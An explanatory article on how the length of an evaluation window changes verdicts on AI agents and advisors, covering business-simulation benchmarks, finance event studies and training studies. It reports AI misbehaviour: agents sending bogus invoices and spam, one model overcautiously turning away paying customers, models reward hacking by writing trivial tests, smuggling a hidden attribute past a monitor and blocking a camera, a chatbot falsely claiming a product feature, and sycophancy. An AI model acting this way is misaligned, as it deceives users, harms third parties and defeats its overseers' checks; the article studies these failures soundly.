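# Choosing evaluation windows for AI agents whose decisions pay off slowly

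## What is an evaluation window, and what can go wrong with it?

An evaluation window is the period after a decision during which an evaluator counts its results. A shop owner who hands the ordering to an AI system in January and checks the profits at the end of March has used a three-month window. The owner has to stop counting at some point to decide whether to keep the system or replace it, but many decisions keep having effects long after that date. A supplier contract can run for years, and a customer who gets poor service in spring may not leave until autumn. The closing date therefore affects the owner's conclusion about the system, and sometimes reverses it.

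Both AI agents and AI advisors raise the problem. An AI agent, usually built on a large language model, reasons about a goal, makes plans and acts with some independence, for example by placing orders, sending messages or moving money. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) likens testing a language model alone to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. An AI advisor recommends actions for a person to take. Its effects are harder to trace, since the person may follow only part of the advice or might have done the same thing without it. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for their users' well-being, points out that well-being outcomes are delayed and hard to observe at scale, so training relies on immediately available signals such as engagement. In effect, such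 training uses an evaluation window of a few minutes for results that may take years to arrive.

### Two agents and three closing dates

Suppose a company tries two agents in two similar branches. Agent A cuts maintenance and raises prices. For the first four months, its branch earns $3,000 a month more than it otherwise would. After that, it earns $1,000 a month less, as machines break down and customers leave. Agent B spends on repairs and on keeping customers. Its branch earns $2,000 a month less than it otherwise would for the first four months, and $2,000 a month more after that.

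The way a decision's costs and benefits spread over time is its payoff curve. A's curve pays early and costs late, and B's does the opposite. Here are the running totals on three possible closing dates:

| Window closes at the end of | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 12 | −8 | A, by 20 |
| Month 12 | 4 | 8 | B, by 4 |
| Month 24 | −8 | 32 | B, by 40 |

A leads B by 6 to 4 at the end of month 10, but B leads by 6 to 5 a month later. Two evaluators who watched the same branches but stopped at these two dates would choose different agents. Even an evaluator who stops after a year, and so correctly chooses B, would wrongly believe that A was better than leaving things alone, because A's total stays above zero until the end of month 16.

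All of these figures are differences from a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the decision, or with another decision-maker. If each branch would have earned 5 a month under its old manager, the accounts under A show a profit of 8 a month for four months and 4 a month afterwards. The branch makes money every month and has earned 112 after two years, but it would have earned 120 under the old manager. The accounts don't show that 120, so somebody has to estimate it, and the verdict on A depends on how accurate the estimate is.

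### The same terms in a working benchmark

A recent test of AI agents has all of these parts. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler where an agent does the buying for 90 days. Each morning the agent reviews the sales records and suppliers' offers, then orders stock. When there isn't enough stock to fill orders from the restaurants and caterers that buy on account, the business can make emergency purchases at about two and a half times the wholesale price or leave the customers short.

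Leaving customers short is cheaper that morning than paying for emergency cover. But in two-thirds of the test's scenarios, customers react by ordering less, and after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short, the business loses two-thirds of an account's volume. So refusing emergency cover has a payoff curve like agent A's, and paying for it has one like agent B's. In one run, an agent using Google's Gemini 4 Argon protected two of its six accounts on day 2. By day 10, the four unprotected accounts had cut their orders by 40 to 50%, while the other two were still ordering in full. A score taken on day 3 would have included the price of the cover but very little of what it saved.

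The window in SMB Bench runs from day 0 to day 89, after which the grader computes the change in the value of the business once. Because the closing date is fixed, decisions made on different days get windows of different lengths. An order placed on day 0 has 90 days to show its effects, while one placed on day 80 has ten, although customers can take weeks to react. An agent could exploit this by neglecting customers towards the end. Bansal and colleagues block that with a closing charge. If earlier shortfalls have shrunk customers' orders, the grader deducts an amount for the demand lost over the following 28 days, valued at 30% of the price. It also writes off stock that the business cannot expect to sell before it spoils.

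SMB Bench's main baseline is a fixed buying rule, a short program that uses no language model. It orders enough from the cheapest supplier to meet expected demand plus a small buffer, and makes $6,412 per 90-day quarter on average. Only three of 16 AI models made more, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, or $1,337 more than the fixed rule. But Bansal and colleagues also wrote a second program that follows the practices of experienced wholesalers. It makes $10,795, so Astra makes $3,046 less than this program. Whether Astra appears to gain or lose money therefore depends on the baseline, even when the agent, the business and the window stay the same. The right comparison depends on who would do the buying if the agent did not. A simulator can at least run each alternative in an identical copy of the business, which no real company can do.

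### What "time horizon" means

The evaluation window is easy to confuse with a much better-known number. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, and this number measures the difficulty of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Among the longer ones was an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. They then had AI agents attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve for each agent:

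probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

So a horizon of eight hours does not mean that the agent works for eight hours, and it certainly does not mean that anyone followed the results for eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the reading that the number is how long an AI can act autonomously, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure has grown quickly. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives GPT-6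 Astra a horizon of about one human working week. That is strong evidence about how hard a job the model can finish. It is hardly any evidence about whether a price the model sets today will look wise in two years, because METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check as soon as the agent stops. Their evaluation window is close to zero. (METR's researchers also use "baseline" differently, for a timed attempt by a human.)

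"Horizon" has further meanings in related work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. In finance, a "long-horizon" study has a window of a year or more. The finance usage is the closest of these to the evaluation window.

These lengths can vary independently. Advice on how much to pay into a pension takes one answer and perhaps an hour of a human adviser's time, but its results emerge over decades. A week of debugging may take thousands of steps, but a test suite can grade the result within minutes.

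Some experiments shorten both the job and the evaluation window. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated company. One trial cut the simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise their cash over the shorter period. No model finished above its starting balance. Because the job was shortened too, the trial cannot show what would happen if the company ran for 500 days and the evaluator stopped counting on day 50.

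### The event study

Finance has the longest experience with choosing windows, through a method called the event study. It measures how an event, such as a merger announcement or a stock split, changed the value of the companies involved. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, trace its standard format to a 1969 study of stock splits and count 565 event studies in five leading journals between 1974 and 2000. The researcher first sets the event date as time 0, then uses a baseline model to predict the return each stock would have had without the event, for instance from the movement of the whole market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If a stock rises 4% on a day when the model predicts 1%, its abnormal return is 3%. The researcher averages the abnormal returns of all the companies in the sample for each day or month, then adds up these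 averages over the window to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. If the average is 3% on the day of the event and −1% on the day after, the two-day CAR is 2%. Economists also use the name "event study" for panel studies, which follow many people, firms or regions and trace the effect of a change period by period.

Like a CAR, the totals for agents A and B are the sum of each month's result minus a baseline, up to the closing date. But an event study usually averages over many companies, whereas someone judging an AI agent may have only one business to look at. And a share price can move on the day of the announcement because investors anticipate later profits, while a cash account records those profits only when they come in.

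### Three errors

Kothari and Warner give two reasons why a measured abnormal return differs from the true effect of the event: the baseline's predictions are imprecise, and returns also move for reasons unrelated to the event. Both sources of error also apply to AI agents, and slow results add a third, because some may arrive after the window closes. The evaluator's choice of closing date affects how large each error is.

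- Truncation error is the part of a decision's effect that the score misses because it arrives after the window closes.
- Noise is the sum of all the ups and downs that the decision did not cause, such as a warm summer or a competitor's bankruptcy, and a longer window lets in more of them.
- Baseline error is a mistake in the estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and a mistake that repeats every month adds up: if the evaluator of agent A puts the old manager's earnings at 4.5 a month when they would have been 5, A's loss of 8 after two years turns into a gain of 4.

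Waiting longer can therefore reduce truncation error, but not steadily, and it makes noise and baseline error worse. Suppose that the effects of both agents end at month 24, so that the true totals are −8 for A and 32 for B. A one-month window gives A a score of 3, which is 11 too high, and a four-month window gives it 12, which is 20 too high. B's score is 34 too low after one month and 40 too low after four. The extra three months make both scores less accurate because the window closes just before A's total starts to fall and B's starts to rise. Each further month brings the scores closer to the true totals only from month 5 onwards, and by then noise and baseline error have been building up since the first day.

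## How do short windows reward short-sighted decisions?

After four months, agent A, which cuts maintenance and raises prices, is $20,000 ahead of agent B, which spends on repairs and on keeping customers. After two years B is $40,000 ahead. An evaluator who stops counting at month 4 can end up with neglected machines and departing customers by three different routes:

- Selection: the evaluator compares the two agents and picks A.
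- Training: a developer trains an agent on four-month scores until it makes decisions like A's.
- Playing to the window: an agent that understands the long-run costs knows when the counting stops, and chooses what will look good on that date.

### Selecting the wrong agent

The company can choose the wrong agent even if neither agent knows about the closing date. It compares their two totals at the end of month 4 and gives A the rest of its branches. If those branches respond as the first one did, each ends up $40,000 worse off over two years than it would have been under B.

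A recent test with real money shows how far a short window can favour inaction. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, AI models think up their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the design. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 of capital per business. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers, and the agents had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses ran for 77 hours, and Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit:

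| Model | Sales | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, so doing nothing would have produced a better result than any of them. Astra came closest to doing nothing, spending only $65 per business on advertising and selling nothing. Fable brought in $698 of the three models' combined $826 in revenue, but it advertised heavily and finished second.

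Advertising costs money straight away, but some of its benefits come later, as customers return or recommend the business and the owner learns which advertisements work. A 77-hour window includes nearly all of the cost and few of these later benefits. Even so, Fable might not have won with more time. Faisal reports that it turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its funeral-programme business took in $338 but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. At Fable's average rate of loss, $1,000 would last about 16 days. After a year, Fable's businesses might be profitable or bankrupt, and Astra's might have found customers or still hold about $900 each. MMM-Bench cannot show which model would lead by then. Andon Labs published the results on 5 December and had released no later figures by the following day. Even the 77-hour ranking is uncertain,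 because one business accounts for about half of Fable's total loss and one accounts for more than half of Astra's.

MMM-Bench is good evidence that scoring over a short window can put an inactive agent first, but it is weak evidence that Astra was inactive because of the scoring. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", which sounds like a deliberate response to a short trial. But according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item on the test, Andon Labs added that this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. Astra also had two habits that had little to do with the closing date. It would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and, as Faisal reports, it applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it rejected people who were ready to pay.

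In an earlier test with an even shorter window, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours none had any revenue, and almost all of them had chosen to sleep for most of the time. Some of the more active models did things that could have brought in money early but caused losses later. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them so heavily that someone complained in a public thread. Nobody paid, but if a few people had, a 72-hour score would have included their money and probably missed the refunds and fraud complaints.

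### Training on a short score

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which they reward good results and adjust the model towards the behaviour that earned the most reward. An action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If scoring stops at month 4, the score includes the $2,000 a month lost to B's repairs but not the benefit of the customers who stay because of them. Training on that score pushes the agent towards A's decisions. The same thing can happen on a scale of minutes when developers train an advisor on users' immediate ratings.

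*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example of how badly a planner with a limited view can do. The planner checks a fixed number of steps ahead before choosing an action, and every reward is one step beyond that limit.

Suppose a task has 25 steps and the planner looks three steps ahead. At the start it chooses between a good action and a decoy. Neither pays anything for three steps. On the fourth step the good action pays $1,000 and the decoy pays nothing, and both lead to another choice of the same kind. There are six such choices in all. Each time, the planner adds up the next three steps, finds zero for both actions, and has to break the tie with a rough guess about which one looks more promising. Wang and colleagues set the guess to favour the decoy. The planner therefore picks the decoy six times and earns nothing, while the best possible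 plan earns $6,000. In general, for a task of H steps, a lookahead of k steps and a largest single reward of R, they prove that the shortfall can be at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With the numbers above, this is $1,000 × ⌊24/4⌋ = $6,000.

This example is a worst case. A planner that broke ties by tossing a coin would earn $3,000 on average, and one that looked four steps ahead would earn the full $6,000, although Wang and colleagues could then build a new task with the rewards on the fifth step. But real decisions can be harder than the example in one respect. If the decoy paid a single dollar immediately, the planner would choose it even without a bad guess. A's price rises also pay early, bringing in money from the first month.

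An agent's lookahead is how far ahead it considers consequences before acting, while the evaluation window is the period over which the evaluator counts results. In the example, the evaluator counts all 25 steps, so the window is long enough and the score of zero correctly reflects the agent's short-sightedness. In the four-month comparison of A and B, the window is too short, however far ahead the agents can look. Training with a short window can also make an agent short-sighted. If a developer counts only three steps after each decision, the good action and the decoy earn the same reward in training, so the agent never learns to prefer the good one.

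Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, on questions that require several steps through a database of linked facts. They included traps, which were first steps that looked best at the time but led to bad paths. The model often took these when it chose one step at a time. Keeping eight candidate paths open helped only a little, while checking two steps ahead helped much more. All three methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed when they forced the trap, so the first decision caused most of the failures. Today's leading models are far more capable, so the experiment is better evidence of how early mistakes affect later steps than of how often a current agent would make them.

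### Playing to the window

A far-sighted agent can also behave as A does. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains why company managers who care about their share price may sacrifice the future for this year's earnings, even when investors see through the trick. Many economists at the time thought that such managers had no reason to do this, because investors would not be fooled.

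In the model, a company's natural earnings each year have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a one-off part. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. The manager can secretly add an amount b to this year's earnings by giving up c(b) next year. The first dollar added costs 1 + r next year, where r is the normal return on the company's stock, and each further dollar costs more, so the company is worth most when b is zero. Stein's examples of this hidden borrowing include spending less on looking after clients and setting prices too high. Outsiders can't easily tell either one from better management, and both are much like what agent A does.

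The manager will sell a fraction π of their shares at this year's price and keep the rest. An extra dollar of earnings this year raises investors' forecast for every later year by α dollars, which adds α/r to the price. The manager goes on borrowing until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

The left side is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year. If the manager sells no shares, π is zero, the right side is 1 + r, and the manager borrows nothing. Suppose instead that r is 10% and the manager sells 10% of the shares. If the lasting changes in earnings are about as large as the one-off swings, α is about 0.62 and the right side is 1.98. The manager will then give up as much as $1.98 next year to show one more dollar of earnings now, even though the company loses value whenever it gives up more than $1.10.

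Investors in the model expect the manager to inflate earnings, so they subtract the expected amount and price the company correctly. The manager still keeps inflating earnings because investors can't see restraint. If the manager stopped, they would subtract the usual amount anyway and take the lower earnings as a sign of a weaker company. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best response to the other leaves both worse off than if they could trust each other.

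An evaluator who watches an AI agent for a few months and projects the results forward is in the same position as the investors. With enough experience, the evaluator could learn how much agents tend to inflate their early results and deduct that amount. The scores would then be right on average, but the agents would still skip repairs. An evaluator who stops counting at the closing date and projects nothing is even easier to mislead, because the agent only has to push its costs past that date. The closing charge in SMB Bench, the simulated produce wholesaler, guards against such delays.

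The size of the problem depends on how much weight the evaluator gives early results. If one-off swings have 100 times the variance of lasting changes, α falls to about 0.1 and the manager stops at $1.34 instead of $1.98. Stein therefore expects less pressure on start-ups whose future depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, because current earnings are weak evidence of how it will do. The problem is also smaller when investors can see what is being cut. A new factory appears in the accounts, so managers have less to gain by cancelling it than by cutting client service. An evaluator could learn more from an AI agent's full log of actions than investors learn from company accounts, provided that the evaluator reads it and can tell thrift from neglect.

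Stein offers a theory but no direct measurements, and warns that this behaviour is hard to test for because the sacrificed investments don't show up in ordinary accounts. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, and the economist Michael Jensen took this as evidence that managers don't underinvest. Stein replies that a manager who demands too high a return will announce only unusually good projects, so prices would rise even if managers were underinvesting.

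Evaluators can test AI agents more directly by announcing a different closing date for the window and changing nothing else. An agent's decisions should then change if it is optimizing for results within the window, but not if it is short-sighted by habit.

### Is the agent itself short-sighted?

Researchers can also study an agent without the score to tell whether the agent or the score is short-sighted. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for the parts that settle choices between sooner and later rewards. They copied internal activity from one run of the model into another and checked whether its choice changed. This test and other methods pointed to the middle and upper layers, above all to one attention layer, where the model combines information from different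 words. Those layers represent time spans from seconds to centuries roughly in order. Just before the model begins its answer, this ordering collapses into a simple preference for the short or the long option.

On a standard questionnaire about money, the language models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were more patient than people. Impatience is measured by a number k, where a reward is worth its amount divided by (1 + k × days of delay). They put k at about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models. At those values, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a typical person and about $67 or more to the models.

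Despite its patience, Qwen3-4B handled deadlines poorly. In another test, it chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model picked the ten-year option about half the time, mostly depending on the order in which the options appeared. Of 29 other models, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An evaluator who scored Qwen3-4B's choices after a year would see poor results and might call the model short-sighted, even though its mistake was choosing money that would arrive too late.

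A language model also probably doesn't have one fixed level of patience. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models many choices between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones, and most of the models showed no consistent pattern of discounting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the preference for sooner or later rewards shifted with context. By adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one layer, they also made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher, though a slightly stronger pattern degraded the model's writing. Most of this work concerns one small model and short questions about money, so it doesn't show how patient a current agent would be after weeks of running a business.

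### Short-sightedness on purpose

Some researchers want to make agents short-sighted as a safety measure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A hack that takes several steps can be hard to catch, because each step may look harmless and an early step may disable the checks on later ones. An agent trained to maximise its total reward over a long task has a reason to attempt such hacks.

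Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward combines the immediate result with an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help or hurt later. The agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that would raise its reward three steps later, because later rewards don't count towards the current step.

Agents A and B show how this can still lead to far-sighted decisions. If A's first four months contribute equally to its later losses, each month of neglect gains $3,000 immediately and costs $5,000 later, so an overseer who foresees the loss scores the month at −$2,000. Each month of B's spending costs $2,000 immediately and brings in $10,000 later, so the overseer scores it at $8,000. An agent that cares only about the current month's reward will therefore choose B's policy. If the overseer doesn't foresee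 the departing customers, the agent will choose A's.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small experiments, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first of these two, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The overseer rewarded tests for being correct but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

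The second experiment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and so scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers altered the nationality.

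In the third experiment, a simple program pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid monitored by a camera. It was supposed to push in one box, but by blocking the camera it could push in two and collect the reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original data to confirm the difference between ordinary training and MONA for a neural-network version. The program cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training, while under MONA it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time.

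In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the program optimised. A longer horizon made cheating more likely when the overseer's forecasts were accurate. When the forecasts were poor, the program needed a longer horizon to finish the task, though some settings still gave good performance without cheating. Lengthening the horizon therefore compensated for poor forecasts, but past a certain point it also allowed cheating.

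MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and an agent still has a reason to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. MONA also requires the overseer to judge plans without seeing how they turn out. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the smuggling came back, because the agent learned to pass hints to the copy. Overseers therefore can't correct for a bad forecast by waiting and rewarding the agent for what actually happened.

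The other drawback is weaker performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn it. A weak overseer can reduce performance much more. When Heath replaced the perfect forecasts in the camera experiment with ones learned from examples, the best version never cheated but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original.

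Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems available in January 2025, because people could probably still detect and fix those systems' reward hacks. They recommended it for cases where people can no longer follow an agent's strategies and a hidden failure would be worse than a missed opportunity.

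## What happens when AI advice is scored early and then again later?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots, usually relies on ratings people give before anyone has acted on the advice. Several research teams have measured the same AI help twice, once during or right after its use and again when they knew more about how it had turned out. The second measurement often changed the verdict, but other things besides time had usually changed between the two measurements.

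### Early gains that reversed

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated an online shop where a chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products meet it. The customer's true utility, U, depends only on the purchase:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing.
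- U = −1 if the product does not meet the requirement.
- U = (lowest price of any product that meets the requirement) ÷ (price paid) if it does.

In one example, a customer chose among three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. The third cost $1,010, and its listing didn't mention the resolution. Buying the cheaper 8K set gave a utility of 1, buying the other 8K set gave 0.77, and buying a set without 8K gave −1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the third set had 8K, and the customer bought it.

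A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated most of the customers in the study and chose the better of two conversations. Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on these preferences. As training went on in the main experiment, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Only a wrong purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked what they needed. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

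In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the simulated customer makes a choice, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then compares the conversations knowing the outcome, such as whether the customer bought the wrong television. The model that simulates the outcome isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. With this training, average utility rose to 0.18 and satisfaction was 0.41. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

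Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person shopped once for a product that had to meet an assigned requirement, and rated the chatbot after making their choice. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
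|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who stopped at the first rating would have called the two chatbots equally good. The ratings changed because people learned what they had bought. But the whole session took about five minutes, so nobody had used the products. Some purchases disappoint only after months of use. The chatbots were also small models that are now old. The simulated customers' preferences matched those of a majority of real people in all ten scenarios that the researchers checked, but ten simple shopping trips are a limited test.

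Hindsight about one purchase can also leave out important information. In another example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and would have been satisfied on learning that it had the right racks, without ever finding out about the cheaper one.

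Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a comparison of two chatbots can be when the evaluator sees only the first N steps after the conversation. Suppose that each step's value lies between r_min and r_max, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The measured difference in utility is then within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

of the true difference. This is an upper limit on truncation error. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, a year of hindsight (N = 12) misses at most 25% of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.99 it can miss 88%, and the evaluator would have to wait more than 11 years to get that down to 25%. Without discounting, the formula gives no limit at all.

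In April 2025, OpenAI reversed its verdict on an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

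Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

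The test on users was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on the same signal as the training, and a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will do well in a test that counts them. But the episode is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and gave no figures on what happened to people who followed the model's advice. It also reversed its decision within days, too soon to see most long-term results.

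A clearer reversal comes from a classroom experiment. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used traditional resources such as textbooks. The students also took an exam without any AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the scores relative to the control group:

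| | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | No significant difference |

Both systems look very successful if they are judged only on practice. But on the exam, students who had used GPT Base did worse than students who had never had AI, and those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as students without AI. Bastani and colleagues think that students relied on GPT Base to get through the problems and didn't learn how to solve them.

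A practice score measures how well the student and the AI do together, while an exam score measures how well the student does alone. The practice score may be more useful for someone who will always have the AI available. But if the aim is to learn mathematics, it would be the wrong measure even if the researchers had collected it a year later.

This may help to explain why longer studies don't always produce different results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no statistically significant link between the length of an intervention and its effect. Even when a course uses AI for a whole term, the test at the end can measure the wrong thing.

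### A gain that faded and costs that stayed

GPT Tutor's large lead in practice had disappeared by the exam. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how a gain can fade. It covers 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. The researchers found these projects by searching for the settings files that Cursor users can add to a project. Most had adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor and collected monthly data on both groups up to August 2025.

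The baseline in the study by He and colleagues comes from a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a project adopting Cursor goes from 1,000 new lines of code a month to 1,500, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect of Cursor is then 300 lines a month, assuming the adopter would otherwise have grown as the others did. They found no significant difference in the two groups' trends before adoption, which makes this assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

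In the first month, the number of lines added rose three- to fivefold, and commits, which are saved batches of changes, rose by 55%. In the second month the increase in commits fell to 14.5%, and after that the researchers found no significant gain in speed. Meanwhile, the code's complexity, a measure of how hard it is to understand, averaged 42% above the baseline after adoption, and an automatic checker gave 30% more warnings about possible faults. Neither increase faded over the six months the researchers tracked after adoption.

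The verdict on Cursor therefore depends heavily on when and how evaluators measure its effects. After one month, it appears to speed up work several times over. Over the whole period, it appears to increase the number of lines added by 29%, with no significant change in commits. In the fourth month alone, there is no clear gain in speed, and the code is more complicated. The only significant gains came in the first two months, so the 29% average is easy to misread as a steady improvement.

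The complicated code seems to explain only part of why the projects slowed down. He and colleagues found that greater complexity reduces the number of lines added in the following month, but they estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out Cursor's benefit, far more than the 42% they observed. They think it highly plausible that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less or gave it up.

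The lasting drawbacks are uncertain too. Larger codebases usually have more total complexity and more warnings. When the researchers allowed for code size and other trends, Cursor's effect on complexity fell to about 9%, and its effect on warnings was no longer significant. Complexity is also only a sign of future maintenance work. The researchers did not measure the hours spent on maintenance, and they point out that complexity measures designed for human code may not suit code written by AI.

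### Differences that disappeared or appeared late

An AI system that appears harmful at first can also look harmless when it is scored later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of personal advice run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about mood and well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards and two to three weeks later.

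Immediately after the conversations, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower on a combined well-being scale than the control group, which had talked about hobbies (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (−0.07 to 0.04), which is not a clear difference. An evaluator who stopped on the first day would have concluded that personal advice is worse for people than a chat about hobbies. Part of the early gap seems to have been a brief lift from the hobby chat. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it cannot show whether the advice was better than nothing.

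At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Those who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. This may be because people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

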